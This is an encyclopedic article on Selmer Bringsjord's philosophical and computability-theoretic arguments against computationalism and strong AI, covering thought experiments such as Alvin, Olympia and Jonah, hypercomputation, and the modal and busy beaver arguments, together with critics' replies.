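# Selmer Bringsjord's arguments against computationalism and strong AI

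## What Bringsjord claims, and the ideas needed to follow him

Selmer Bringsjord (born 1958) is a logician, philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Since the 1980s he has argued against computationalism, the view that minds are information processors no more powerful than Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He also rejects strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed machine would have a mind, not merely act as if it had one.

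Bringsjord is optimistic about AI as engineering. His 1992 book, *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, defends a two-part thesis, which he restates in *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1994). The first part is that AI will keep producing machines that pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. The second is that what he calls the person-building project, the attempt to make a machine that really is a person, is bound to fail. In the book's introduction, he expects machines to reach something close to the film *Blade Runner*, where it takes an elaborate pupil scanner to tell androids from humans.

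The two sides are compatible only if being a person involves more than behaving like one. Bringsjord thinks it does, for reasons that include consciousness and free will. He says less about what a person is. In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) complains that Bringsjord doesn't define "person" when he denies that anyone will build one.

Bringsjord earned his doctorate at Brown University under Roderick Chisholm, a philosopher known for his work on knowledge and free will, with a 1987 dissertation called *The Failure of Computationalism*. He now directs the Rensselaer AI & Reasoning Lab, which builds AI systems on formal logic. According to Aarhus University's page *Selmer Bringsjord*, he spends considerable engineering time on ever-smarter machines while claiming to have deduced the permanent superiority of the human mind by "armchair" reasoning. He has not changed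 his mind since. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) is a draft of the "Yes" half of a debate book in which Bringsjord was to take the "No" half, and in 2026 Bringsjord's web page still announced a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence.

### Three books and three claims

*What Robots Can and Can't Be* sets out the two-sided thesis and argues against the claim that persons are automata. In *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (2000), Bringsjord and Ferrucci report on five years spent building a story generator, BRUTUS, and ask what a machine author can and cannot do. In *Superminds* (2003), Bringsjord and Zenzen present a theory that human beings process information both below and above the level of ordinary computers, and also have properties that no machine, however powerful, could have.

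It is easy to run together three different claims in this work:

- Machines cannot be persons.
- Human minds exceed the Turing limit, the boundary between the functions that a Turing machine can compute and those that it cannot.
- Machines cannot match human performance.

The 1992 book argues for the claim about persons and against the claim about performance, at least as far as a Turing test can measure performance. *Superminds* defends both the claim about persons and the claim about the Turing limit. Christian Posthoff's review lists the aims in the book's opening manifesto: to overthrow computationalism, to establish that minds include ordinary computation, computation beyond the Turing limit and phenomenal consciousness, and to defend a practical approach to AI that concentrates on working systems. The 2000 book is harder to place. It aims for machines that write first-rate fiction,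 but, as the digital media blog Grand Text Auto (2008) recounts, it also argues at length that nobody can accurately simulate human creativity on a machine.

Bringsjord makes the performance claim most openly in a short conference paper, *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009). The paper quotes Descartes' prediction that machines would never use language as people do, and that they would need a special adaptation for every kind of action, whereas human reason serves for all of them. Bringsjord calls it a "brute fact" that this prediction still stands, and he counts it as empirical evidence that human minds exceed the Turing limit. This is odd evidence for him to rely on, because his own 1992 thesis predicts machines that pass ever harder tests of conversation, and he would lose the evidence as soon as one of them did what Descartes thought impossible.

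The claims are also less closely connected than they seem. If persons essentially have powers beyond the Turing limit, then no Turing machine is a person. The converse does not follow, because a Turing machine might reproduce everything that people do and still not be a person because it lacks consciousness. A mind above the Turing limit also need not outperform a computer in any test that anyone could run. A human life contains a finite number of questions and answers, and a Turing machine can reproduce any finite set of them by looking them up in a table, so no transcript, however long, could prove that its author was more than a Turing machine. This is one reason Bringsjord's main arguments are deductions rather than experiments.

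The word "computationalism" needs some care too. In a 1998 paper that Rapaport quotes, Bringsjord packs five propositions into it:

- The functions that people can compute mechanically are exactly the Turing-computable ones.
- Persons are Turing machines.
- The Turing test is valid.
- Computationalists will succeed in building persons.
- Computationalists will succeed in building machines that pass the Turing test.

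Bringsjord accepts the last of these and denies the one before it. A critic can refute the whole package by refuting any single item, so it is easy to attack. *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2005), by Bringsjord and colleagues, uses the narrower sense, on which computationalism is only the claim that persons process information at or below the Turing limit. Most of what follows concerns this narrower sense.

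### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which act as a small working memory. A program is a finite list of instructions. As Copeland explains in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, each instruction specifies, for one combination of state and symbol, what to write on the square, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or halt.

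A complete program can have a single state and two instructions. A number n appears on the tape as a row of n 1s, and the head starts over the leftmost one. If the head is over a 1, the machine leaves it alone and moves right; if it is over a blank, the machine writes a 1 and halts. The machine moves to the end of the row, adds a 1 and stops, so it computes the function n + 1. If the second instruction is changed to "over a blank, move right", the machine keeps moving along the empty tape and never stops.

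A Turing machine is crude, but no ordinary computer can compute more. Copeland points out that a Cray supercomputer can compute less, because its memory is bounded. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains that machine's program in coded form. So programs can be inputs to other programs.

Bringsjord states the Turing limit in terms of sets. Let F be the set of all functions from the natural numbers (or pairs, triples and so on of them) to the natural numbers, and let T be the subset of F that Turing machines can compute. Multiplication is in T. Neural networks, as cognitive scientists usually model them, compute exactly the functions in T, and so do standard quantum computers. Some of these machines are much faster than others, but a better chip or a bigger network still can't compute a function outside T, even with unlimited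 time.

The best-known task beyond the limit is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a program works through the decimal digits of π and stops only when it finds a thousand 7s in a row. Running it may not settle whether it ever stops, because a program that is still running after a trillion steps may stop later. Solving the halting problem would require a general method that always gives an answer.

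There is no such method for a Turing machine, and the proof is short. Suppose that there were a program H that took the text of any program p and any input x, and always halted with the correct answer to the question "Does p halt on x?" Then a programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and works like this:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
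2. If H answers "yes", loop forever.
3. If H answers "no", halt.

D can be run on its own text. If D halts on that input, H must have output "yes", which makes D loop forever. If D does not halt, H must have output "no", which makes D halt. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with every program down the side and every program's text along the top, the diagonal shows what each program does when it runs on its own text, and D does the opposite of each program there.

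The same trick shows how common uncomputable functions are. Suppose somebody had a numbered list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of all the functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from every fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. No list, therefore, can hold all the functions. The computable ones do fit on a list, because each has a program and programs can be counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) makes the same point about real numbers. The functions that remain in F without the computable ones are still too many to list, and in that sense almost all functions are uncomputable.

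Bringsjord concludes that, if the brain only does what neural networks do, people cannot compute almost all functions. This is true, but it is no reason to think that people can compute more than neural networks can. Descriptions in English are also finite strings of symbols, so nobody could specify more than a listable collection of functions. Anyone who wants to show that human minds exceed the Turing limit has to name a particular function and argue that people can compute it. Bringsjord's modal argument does this with the halting problem, and the 2005 paper does it with the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of 1s that a halting machine of a given size can leave on an initially blank tape.

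### Hypercomputation

Hypercomputation means computing functions beyond the Turing limit, using machines that mathematicians have defined but nobody has built. The easiest to picture is an accelerating Turing machine. It has the same tape, head and kind of program as any other Turing machine, but its first step takes 1/2 second, its second 1/4, its third 1/8, and so on. After n steps, 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds have passed, so every step is finished before one second is up. The machine therefore completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, which philosophers call a supertask. Copeland, in *Accelerating Turing Machines* (2002), traces this timing back to a lecture that Bertrand Russell gave in Boston in 1914. Russell later wrote that running through the whole expansion of π was "medically impossible", in answer to a philosopher who had called it logically impossible.

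Such a machine would determine whether any program p halts on an input x. It would write 0 on a reserved square of its tape, then imitate p step by step, changing the 0 to a 1 if p halts. After one second, a 1 on the square means that p halts, while a 0 means that the machine has gone through all infinitely many steps of p without reaching a halt, so p never halts. The diagonal proof still holds because it rules out only a machine that must answer after finitely many steps.

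In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson questioned whether this idea is coherent by imagining a lamp whose button someone presses infinitely often at the same accelerating pace. He argued that the lamp cannot be on at the end, because each time it went on it went off again, and that by the same reasoning it cannot be off. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the instructions determine the lamp's state at every moment before the end but not at the end, so there is no contradiction. Thomson later called his own argument "worthless". The reserved square poses less of a problem than the lamp because it changes at most once, but Benacerraf's point still applies to it. The description of the machine must add that a square which has stopped changing keeps its symbol when the second is up.

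Experts disagree about whether the machine then counts as a Turing machine that solves the halting problem. Shagrir (2004), in *Super-tasks, accelerating Turing machines and uncomputability*, concludes that no accelerating Turing machine solves it. Copeland and Shagrir (2011), in *Do accelerating Turing machines compute the uncomputable*, distinguish two senses of computing the halting function. They conclude that no accelerating machine computes it in the internal sense, which requires roughly that the machine deliver its answer and halt by its own program. Whether one computes it in the external sense, where an outside clock fixes when to read the answer, depends on how one conceives of a Turing machine. The label matters little for Bringsjord's purposes. He needs the mathematics of such devices to be consistent, and little in this dispute threatens that. He also needs human minds to have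 something like their power, which is much harder to establish.

### Church's thesis

Church's thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently in the 1930s, is the claim that every function a person can compute by a mechanical procedure is Turing-computable. Many people assume that logicians settled then that a Turing machine can compute anything a mind can, and they usually have this thesis in mind.

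"Mechanical" is a technical term here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanical procedure must consist of a finite number of exact instructions; it must produce the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and it must demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity. When Turing was writing, a "computer" was a person who carried out such procedures for a living, and he set out to model these clerks.

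So the thesis limits what people can do by rote, but leaves open whether everything they do when they invent a proof or write a story is work by rote. Getting from Church's thesis to computationalism requires a further premise, that all human thinking amounts to following mechanical procedures, which Bringsjord denies. Copeland similarly points out that Turing's thesis places no limit on what some machine other than a Turing machine might compute, and as far as anyone knows the brain could be such a machine. One can therefore accept Church's thesis and still reject computationalism, although Bringsjord and Zenzen also attack the thesis itself.

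Rapaport, who thinks computationalism is probably true, allows that the brain may not run algorithms. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, and a computer can calculate where they will be, yet the solar system is arguably not executing a program. Thinking could likewise be computable even if the brain does not run algorithms. To refute this version of computationalism, one has to show that no set of rules could produce the same results as human thinking, not just that people do not think by following rules.

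## Can a machine be a person? The arguments from consciousness, realization and free will

Most of Bringsjord's 1992 arguments against the person-building project share a simple form:

1. Persons have the property F.
2. Automata cannot have F.
3. Therefore, persons are not automata.

An automaton is an abstract computing machine, such as a Turing machine, or a physical device that works as one. Depending on the chapter, F is conscious experience, free will or infallible knowledge of one's own mind. Bringsjord also tries mathematical insight as F in a chapter on Gödel's theorem.

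The argument is valid in form, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is weaker than it looks. It is somewhat weaker, because building a person out of something other than an automaton would complete the person-building project without contradicting the conclusion. The step from automata to real computers also needs defending, since real computers can malfunction in ways that abstract automata can't, such as by overheating or dropping a bit. Neil Rickert's 1995 review of the book in the online journal *Psycoloquy* is titled "A Computer Is Not an Automaton".

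In the introduction to *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, Bringsjord promises precise, step-by-step deductions for every claim that might look implausible. A deduction about all automata has to cover machines that nobody has thought of yet, so a premise that only sounds right about present machines is not enough. The philosopher Larry Hauser reviewed the book in *Minds and Machines* in 1997. Bringsjord (2000) replied in *Clarifying the Logic of Anti-Computationalism*, and Hauser (2000) answered him in the same volume with *Ordinary Devices*.

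### Alvin and the long-lost friend

Alvin has never met a long-lost friend, but he knows every formal fact about such meetings: what program runs in a person at that moment, what state it is in and what it does next. Then he meets a friend he had lost touch with years ago, and finds out what it is like. In outline, the argument goes:

1. If persons are automata, every fact about a person's meeting with a long-lost friend is a formal fact.
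2. Alvin knows all the formal facts before he meets his friend.
3. Before he meets his friend, Alvin does not know what such a meeting is like.
4. So some fact about the meeting is not formal, and persons are not automata.

Bringsjord formalized the argument in an appendix to the book's opening chapter, and he and Ferrucci later used it against the idea of a computer that writes sophisticated fiction.

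Alvin closely resembles Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. Mary is a brain scientist who has spent her life in black-and-white surroundings and knows, by description, everything about color. When she first sees color, she seems to learn something. Jackson used this case to attack physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Bringsjord replaces physical facts with formal ones to attack computationalism.

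The substitution matters less than one might expect. If Alvin also knew every biological fact about his brain, the meeting would presumably still teach him something, so the argument, if it works, applies to neurons as well as silicon. Bringsjord may be happy with that. In a Mind Matters podcast (2024), the host, Pat Flynn, introduces a conversation in which he and Bringsjord are to argue that at least some aspect of the human person is immaterial.

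Ronald de Sousa disputes the premise that Alvin doesn't know what the meeting will be like. In his review of *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, he charges Bringsjord and Ferrucci with assuming what they set out to prove. He says thought experiments reveal only "what we think we would think if something were the case". The story could instead end with Alvin's complete third-person knowledge giving him the first-person knowledge too, without obvious contradiction. Bringsjord and Ferrucci need to show that this ending is contradictory, so they can't assume it as a premise.

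De Sousa is right about the burden of proof, though most people probably share the intuition about Alvin. A computationalist can accept that intuition and still resist the conclusion. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognizing red, but learns no new fact. The same could be true of Alvin. Jackson later gave up the conclusion he had drawn from Mary's case.

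Another reply comes from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine can hold on its tape a complete description of another machine's state without being in that state itself. If Alvin is an automaton, he can likewise know everything about the program that runs during a reunion without running it, and he would have to meet his friend to run it. Computationalism therefore predicts that the meeting will change him in a way that his studies did not. Bringsjord could rightly answer that this does not explain why the new state feels like anything, but nobody can yet explain why brain states do either.

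Schubert's *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* presents a newer thought experiment, similar to Alvin, that avoids the question of what anyone learns. He imagines human "sensory mimics", who receive only symbolic, propositional information through some of their senses. He uses them to argue against treating AI systems as conscious just because they interact with people in a humanlike way. This supports Bringsjord's separation of behavior from experience, but it does not show that every automaton lacks experience.

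### Arbitrary realization

A Turing machine can be made of anything that supplies enough distinguishable marks and something to move them according to the rules. Stones on a very long roll of toilet paper would do for the tape. Philosophers have imagined stranger computers, and in 1978 Ned Block asked whether the population of China, organized by radio to act like the parts of one brain, would have a mind. Bringsjord's argument from arbitrary realization uses this freedom:

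1. If persons are automata, then there is some program such that anything that runs it is conscious.
2. Any program can run on all sorts of materials, including beer cans joined by string.
3. Beer cans joined by string would not be conscious, whatever program they ran.
4. Therefore, persons are not automata.

A computationalist might reject the first premise by arguing that a mind needs more than a program. Rapaport, for instance, holds that a system of symbols can have meaning for itself if it is rich enough and has input and output connections with the outside world. But meeting these conditions would only make the example more elaborate, since an engineer could attach cameras and microphones to the beer cans.

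The second premise depends on what it takes to run a program. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2011) says that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. A heap of cans fails this test, because each can would have to push the right others, and push different ones if the input were different. A huge system of cans engineered to do this would pass. Chalmers also holds that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind, so he has to accept that such a system could think.

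So the argument rests on the third premise, and the main case for that premise is that denying it sounds absurd. Two of the 1994 *Psycoloquy* reviews have agnosticism in their titles: Marina Brown and Joseph O'Rourke's "Agnosticism about the Arbitrary Realization Argument" and Brian Scholl's "Intuitions, Agnosticism, and Conscious Robots". McClelland (2024) defends a more general agnosticism in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*. He argues that a verdict on whether an AI could be conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, not intuition, and that both those who tie consciousness to biology and those who tie it to function overestimate what the evidence shows. By that standard, nobody is justified in asserting or denying the third premise.

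In any case, the idea's apparent absurdity is a poor guide to whether it is true. As de Sousa remarks about a similar appeal to imagination, a soup of neurotransmitters and ions doesn't look capable of discovering anything either. People know that brains can make discoveries only because they have brains themselves. A beer-can computer with as many working parts as a brain would need billions of cans, and nobody who finds the idea silly pictures that many.

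### Olympia

Bringsjord's chapter on arbitrary realization ends with a more careful argument, from a machine called Olympia. It comes from Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, who asks which properties of the brain are essential to having a mind and which are accidental. Suppose that a certain program makes any machine conscious while it runs on a certain input. Simplified, the construction then goes like this:

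1. Record every step that an ordinary machine takes when it runs the program on that input.
2. Build Olympia, a device that goes through the same steps in the same order by a mechanism as simple as a music box. Olympia would do exactly the same whatever the input was. It is therefore not running the program, because a machine that runs a program must be able to respond correctly to other inputs.
3. At each step, attach a spare ordinary machine that would take over if the input were different. Olympia with its spares would respond correctly to every input, so it does run the program.

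The input never differs, so the spares never move. A computationalist apparently has to say that Olympia is conscious with the spares and unconscious without them, although the same parts move in the same way in both cases. On this view, jamming the spares with a wedge would make the machine lose consciousness without changing what it was doing.

The Olympia argument is better than the one about beer cans because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a strange material can be conscious. It assumes instead that parts which do nothing during an experience can't affect whether the experience occurs. That is plausible, but a computationalist can deny it, since on Chalmers' account of implementation, what the parts would do in other circumstances belongs to the machine's causal structure. Brains raise a similar puzzle. Suppose that an experimenter recorded the firing of every neuron in a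 patient's brain during a headache, and the next day forced the neurons to fire on the same schedule. Anyone who doubts that the patient would feel the headache again already thinks that more matters than which neurons actually fire. The Olympia argument therefore commits computationalists to the uncomfortable view that idle parts can affect whether an experience occurs, but it doesn't show that computationalism is contradictory.

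### Jonah

Bringsjord's argument from Jonah adapts John Searle's Chinese room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the original thought experiment, in which Searle follows a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door of his room. His answers convince the people outside that somebody in the room speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the language. Searle concludes that a program could make a computer appear to understand language but could not make it actually understand.

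A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Jonah is meant to block this reply. He is a savant who can take in a program, picture a simple computer running it and read off the output, all in his head. With no room or rulebook, the whole system is inside Jonah, who still understands no Chinese.

Opponents then reply that Jonah's ignorance doesn't settle the question, since a second mind might exist in the same head. David Cole developed this idea of a "virtual person" in 1991, and elsewhere in the book Bringsjord criticizes Cole's case for person building. The idea of a second mind sounds extravagant, but Jonah's testimony can't refute it because he would have no access to that mind's thoughts.

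Rapaport rejects the premise that symbols in a machine have no meaning for the machine. He imagines a program that computes greatest common divisors, knows some arithmetic and can converse in English. When asked what it is doing, the program can explain what greatest common divisors are and how it finds them, much as a student who has just learned the method could. Rapaport sees no good reason to say that the student understands and the program does not. Searle would answer that the explanation is only more symbols, which leaves both sides close to repeating their original positions.

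Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, calls Searle's argument "logically and scientifically a dud" when Searle's followers direct it against the claim that computers can or do think. He classes it as an ignoratio elenchi, an argument that supports a conclusion other than the one in dispute. The same objection applies to the Jonah case, which shows at most that understanding is more than running a program. A computer that runs the program might also understand.

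In the Mind Matters conversation, Flynn and Bringsjord add a similar, later argument from the philosopher James Ross. Formal thinking is determinate, meaning that its content is unambiguous, but no physical thing can be determinate. Formal thinking is therefore not physical. A pocket calculator illustrates the second premise. All the sums it ever does fit addition, but they also fit a function that agrees with addition up to some enormous number and then differs. But all the sums a person ever does fit both functions too. A defender of the argument has to say that people nevertheless mean addition in a way that no physical fact about them could explain, which is very close to the argument's conclusion.

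### Free will

The free will argument starts from an old dilemma. If earlier events determine everything a person does, nobody controls what they do. If some human actions have no determining cause, they happen by chance, and nobody controls those either. Yet people do control some of their actions. Bringsjord's solution is what he calls iterative agent causation, and he argues that automata are incapable of it.

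Agent causation is the doctrine, which Bringsjord's teacher Chisholm also defended, that a person can cause something directly, rather than just being the place where one event causes another. On an iterated version of the doctrine, the person also controls this act of causing. When Anna makes a decision, she also brings it about that she brings the decision about, and so on without end. An automaton, by contrast, changes state because its program and input make it do so, or because of a random element.

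Many philosophers reject the dilemma because they think people can control their actions even if determinism is true. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies a view of this kind to machines. List argues that we should ask whether explaining a system's behavior requires treating it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, rather than look for a mysterious property or indeterministic algorithms. A machine could meet that condition.

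The premise about automata is also harder to defend than it looks. A neuron fires because of its inputs and its chemistry, perhaps with some randomness, so the dilemma applies to brains as much as to computers. If agent causation can exist in a creature whose neurons work like that, Bringsjord needs to explain why it could not exist in a computer.

### Infallible introspection

The last argument before the book's conclusion concerns what people know about their own minds. People can be wrong about almost anything, but perhaps not about how things seem to them. Bringsjord calls his version of this idea "hyper-weak incorrigibilism": necessarily, if you believe that you seem to be in pain, then you seem to be in pain. The same goes for seeming to be sad, seeming to see a ghost and so on. Rapaport reconstructs the argument roughly as follows, for a robot r:

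1. If r is a person, r has every significant mental property that persons have, including this infallibility.
2. For r to believe something is for a formula that expresses it to be in r's knowledge base.
3. So it must be impossible for the formula "r seems to be in pain" to be in the knowledge base when r does not seem to be in pain.
4. But a hardware fault could put the formula there at a time when r does not seem to be in pain.
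5. So r is not infallible, and r is not a person.

P stands for "r seems to be in pain", K for the knowledge base, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". The third line is then □("P" ∈ K → P), which contradicts the fourth, ◇("P" ∈ K ∧ ¬P).

The second line describes only "logicist" engineering, which builds minds out of explicit formulas and which Bringsjord distinguishes from work with neural networks. The language models of 2026 are neural networks and contain no list of formulas that constitutes their beliefs, so the argument as it stands does not apply to them.

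Rapaport thinks that Bringsjord's argument fails even against logicist robots. He suggests that seeming to be in pain is just believing oneself to be in pain. On this reading, hyper-weak incorrigibilism is the claim that if a robot believes that it believes itself to be in pain, then it does believe itself to be in pain. This is trivially true of any robot whose knowledge base stores both beliefs as the same formula. Bringsjord offered a counterexample in discussion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines seem to differ in length even to someone who sincerely believes that they are equal, so things can seem a certain way to someone who doesn't believe they are that way. Rapaport accepted the example but replied that it is about lines, and that for properties like being in pain, seeming and believing are the same.

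He also describes how a more sophisticated robot would cope with the fault. His group's program Cassie can represent "I believe that I am in pain" separately from "I am in pain". Suppose Cassie believes "I am not in pain", and a fault inserts "I believe that I am in pain". A built-in rule then adds "I am in pain", Cassie's belief-revision system detects that this contradicts "I am not in pain", and she gives up one of the two. Either way, her beliefs about her beliefs are correct again. This isn't quite enough, because Bringsjord's premise includes the word "necessarily", and another fault could disable the rule or the revision system.

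Rapaport's best point is to ask why a fault in the brain couldn't also cause a mismatch between a human being's beliefs and seemings. If it could, persons lack the infallibility that Bringsjord attributes to them. If it couldn't, something must guarantee that the two always match in humans, and Bringsjord would have to explain why a robot couldn't have the same guarantee.

### Rapaport's case for machine persons

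Rapaport agrees with Bringsjord that engineers will build machines that pass the Turing test, but argues that such machines will inevitably be persons, even if Bringsjord can repair his arguments, because people will treat them morally as if they were persons and the concept of a person will widen to include them. He compares this concept to an abstract data type, which in programming is a specification that different pieces of code can implement in different ways. Humans implement "person", and corporations do too in law. He says that it is already wrong to harm animals, and that it seems more wrong the more intelligent they are, so people would owe intelligent robots at least as much consideration.

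This is partly a prediction about how people will use a word, and Bringsjord could accept it while denying that anybody had built what he means by a person. A corporation, for example, is a legal person but feels nothing. The comparison with animals is more relevant. But hurting a dog is wrong mainly because the dog suffers, however clever it is, and Bringsjord and his critics disagree about whether a machine that passes the Turing test can suffer. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody knows whether such systems could be conscious, and that nobody will know before engineers have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. People would then have to decide how to treat those machines without knowing whether they can be harmed.

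## Do human minds compute what Turing machines cannot?

Bringsjord's other main attack on computationalism concerns only what people can work out, not consciousness or free will. Rapaport thinks that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. Bringsjord has offered several such arguments, but Rapaport thinks that no argument of this kind has won general acceptance.

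### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The traditional argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. For any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove G, so G is true. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so it cannot prove its own G, whereas a person can see that G is true. But G is true only if the system is consistent. A person may not know whether a large and complicated system is consistent, and the system itself can usually prove "if this system is consistent, then G".

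The physicist Roger Penrose restated the argument in terms of the halting problem. Suppose a program A contains every method by which mathematicians can show that a computation never halts. Penrose constructs a computation that never halts, although A cannot show this. He argues that mathematicians can see that it never halts, so A does not contain all their methods. In *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, Bringsjord (2000) replied that this reasoning leaves premises unstated, contains technical slips and at best commits a fallacy, such as begging the question or equivocating.

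One of Penrose's slips, treating a computation on two numbers as identical to a computation on one, is easy to fix. In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem*, a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised, Kellett (2005) requires only that the two halt in the same cases. But Kellett's proof still assumes that A is sound, meaning that it never classifies a halting computation as running forever. So mathematicians can see only that the computation never halts *if* A is sound. To conclude that it never halts, they would have to know that all their own methods taken together are sound. Penrose's later version of the argument is invalid in the formal system of truth and provability that Koellner sets up to test it in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*.

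Bringsjord kept some sympathy for Penrose. The chapter of *Superminds* that refutes Penrose ends by distilling his "promising intuitions". But Bringsjord's own arguments do not require anyone to see that their own Gödel sentence is true.

### The modal argument

Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004), in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, argue from what people could possibly do. "Possibly" is meant in the logical or mathematical sense, so it covers anything that involves no contradiction, even if physics forbids it. Let M₀ be a Turing machine whose halting problem no Turing machine can solve. *Hyperminds*, a chapter of Apostolos Syropoulos's book *Hypercomputation* (2008), sets out the argument in roughly this way:

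1. For every Turing machine M, there is an input i such that M could not possibly determine whether M₀ halts on i.
2. Every person is a Turing machine.
3. So for every person, there is an input i such that the person could not possibly determine whether M₀ halts on i.
4. But for every person and every input i, the person could possibly determine whether M₀ halts on i.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so persons are not Turing machines.

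D(x, M₀, i) means "x determines whether M₀ halts on i". Line 1, ∀M∃i ¬◇D(M, M₀, i), is Turing's theorem. Line 4 is ∀P∀i ◇D(P, M₀, i). According to a reviewer's summary, *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* supports line 4 on the grounds that we can imagine a person performing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The reviewer adds that someone could well find this unconvincing.

An accelerating Turing machine does the same thing, so if people may speed up without limit, machines should be allowed to as well, and line 1 is then false. If neither may speed up, line 1 is true but line 4 is unsupported. The argument works only if "possibly" includes supertasks for people and excludes them for machines. The philosopher Eric Steinhart makes no such distinction in *Supermachines and Superminds*. He argues that if minds are computational and infinitely complex machines exist, some of those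 machines have minds that perform infinitely many mental operations.

Bringsjord and Arkoudas consider a similar objection, that their argument would also prove that digital computers aren't Turing machines. According to *Hyperminds*, they reply that line 4, restated for digital computers, would be true only if every digital computer were a hypercomputer. A critic can likewise say that line 4 itself would be true only if every person were a hypercomputer.

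They might insist that a Turing machine, by definition, has to answer after finitely many steps, so an accelerating machine doesn't count as one. But then line 3 follows only if persons are *necessarily* Turing machines, and a computationalist who is making a claim about how human minds actually work needn't accept that. A laptop running a chess program could have been running a spreadsheet, so the limits of the chess program aren't the limits of what the laptop could do. Similarly, Anna's mind may in fact work as a Turing machine even if, in some imaginary world, she thinks infinitely fast and her mind works as something else.

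### Could anything compute by supertask?

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that neither people nor machines could compute in this way. He is arguing against Copeland, not Bringsjord. Because of Benacerraf's point about Thomson's lamp, an accelerating machine has an output only if its designer adds a bridging rule, for example that a certain variable changes only when the program changes it.

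Müller then asks what happens when such a machine computes the digits of π and writes each one into the variable, overwriting the previous one. After one second, the variable must hold some digit. It can't be the last digit of π, because π has no last digit, and the program would have overwritten any other digit with the next one. So the machine has no output without a bridging rule, and adding one leads to a contradiction.

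A machine for the halting problem seems less problematic because its indicator changes at most once. Müller grants that neither "yes" nor "no" would be contradictory, and looks for a principle that permits this machine but forbids the one for π. He tries, for instance, the principle that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes. But if the answer is "no", the indicator's being off is the effect of infinitely many steps, so this principle forbids both machines.

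A simpler way to avoid the contradiction is to restrict the bridging rule to squares that stop changing before the second is up. The rule then doesn't apply to the variable for π. Müller could object that this restriction is ad hoc and doesn't explain how infinitely many steps cause an output. That is a fair objection to a machine someone proposes to build. But Müller himself says that his argument concerns physical possibility, and he sees little hope of proving hypercomputation contradictory. Bringsjord and Arkoudas need only logical possibility, so Müller's argument threatens their modal argument less than the accelerating machine does.

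### The busy beaver argument

*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds*, which its abstract calls "formidable, not conclusive", relies on people's success in working out values of the busy beaver function, Σ(n). The function comes from a competition that the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. Every two-symbol Turing machine with n states starts on a blank tape, and each one that halts scores the number of 1s it leaves behind. Σ(n) is the highest score, and its first four values are 1, 4, 6 and 13.

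There are finitely many machines for each n, so Σ(n) is always a definite number. The difficulty is telling which machines never halt. Σ grows faster than any computable function, and the next value after 13 is in the thousands.

Bringsjord and his colleagues state computationalism as the claim that every person is some Turing machine of complexity at most k, where complexity is, say, the number of states plus the number of instructions. Their argument then runs:

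1. Every person is a Turing machine of complexity at most k.
2. There is a number N such that no Turing machine of complexity at most k can determine Σ(n) for any n from N upwards.
3. Some people have determined the first few values of Σ.
4. If people can determine Σ(n), they can eventually determine Σ(n+1).
5. By lines 3 and 4, people can determine Σ(n) for every n, including N.
6. By lines 1 and 2, people cannot determine Σ(N), which contradicts line 5.

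Line 2 is a theorem. Suppose that a machine with c states can turn a large number n into Σ(n). Adding about log₂ n states is enough to write n on a blank tape first, and a few more can add an extra 1 to the answer. The enlarged machine would leave Σ(n) + 1 ones on the tape. But if n is sufficiently larger than c, this machine has fewer than n states, so by the definition of Σ it cannot leave more than Σ(n) ones. The original machine must therefore fail at every such n. Since only finitely many machines have complexity at most k, they all fail beyond some point.

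The limit k matters because for each single n, some Turing machine gives the right answer simply by printing it. Without k, a computationalist could say that people determine each new value by becoming a bigger machine. This is close to an idea of Gödel's that inspired the argument. *Hypercomputing Minds* (Hertel 2020) quotes Gödel's objection to Turing that a mind may have finitely many states at each stage of its development, while the number of these states converges to infinity as it develops.

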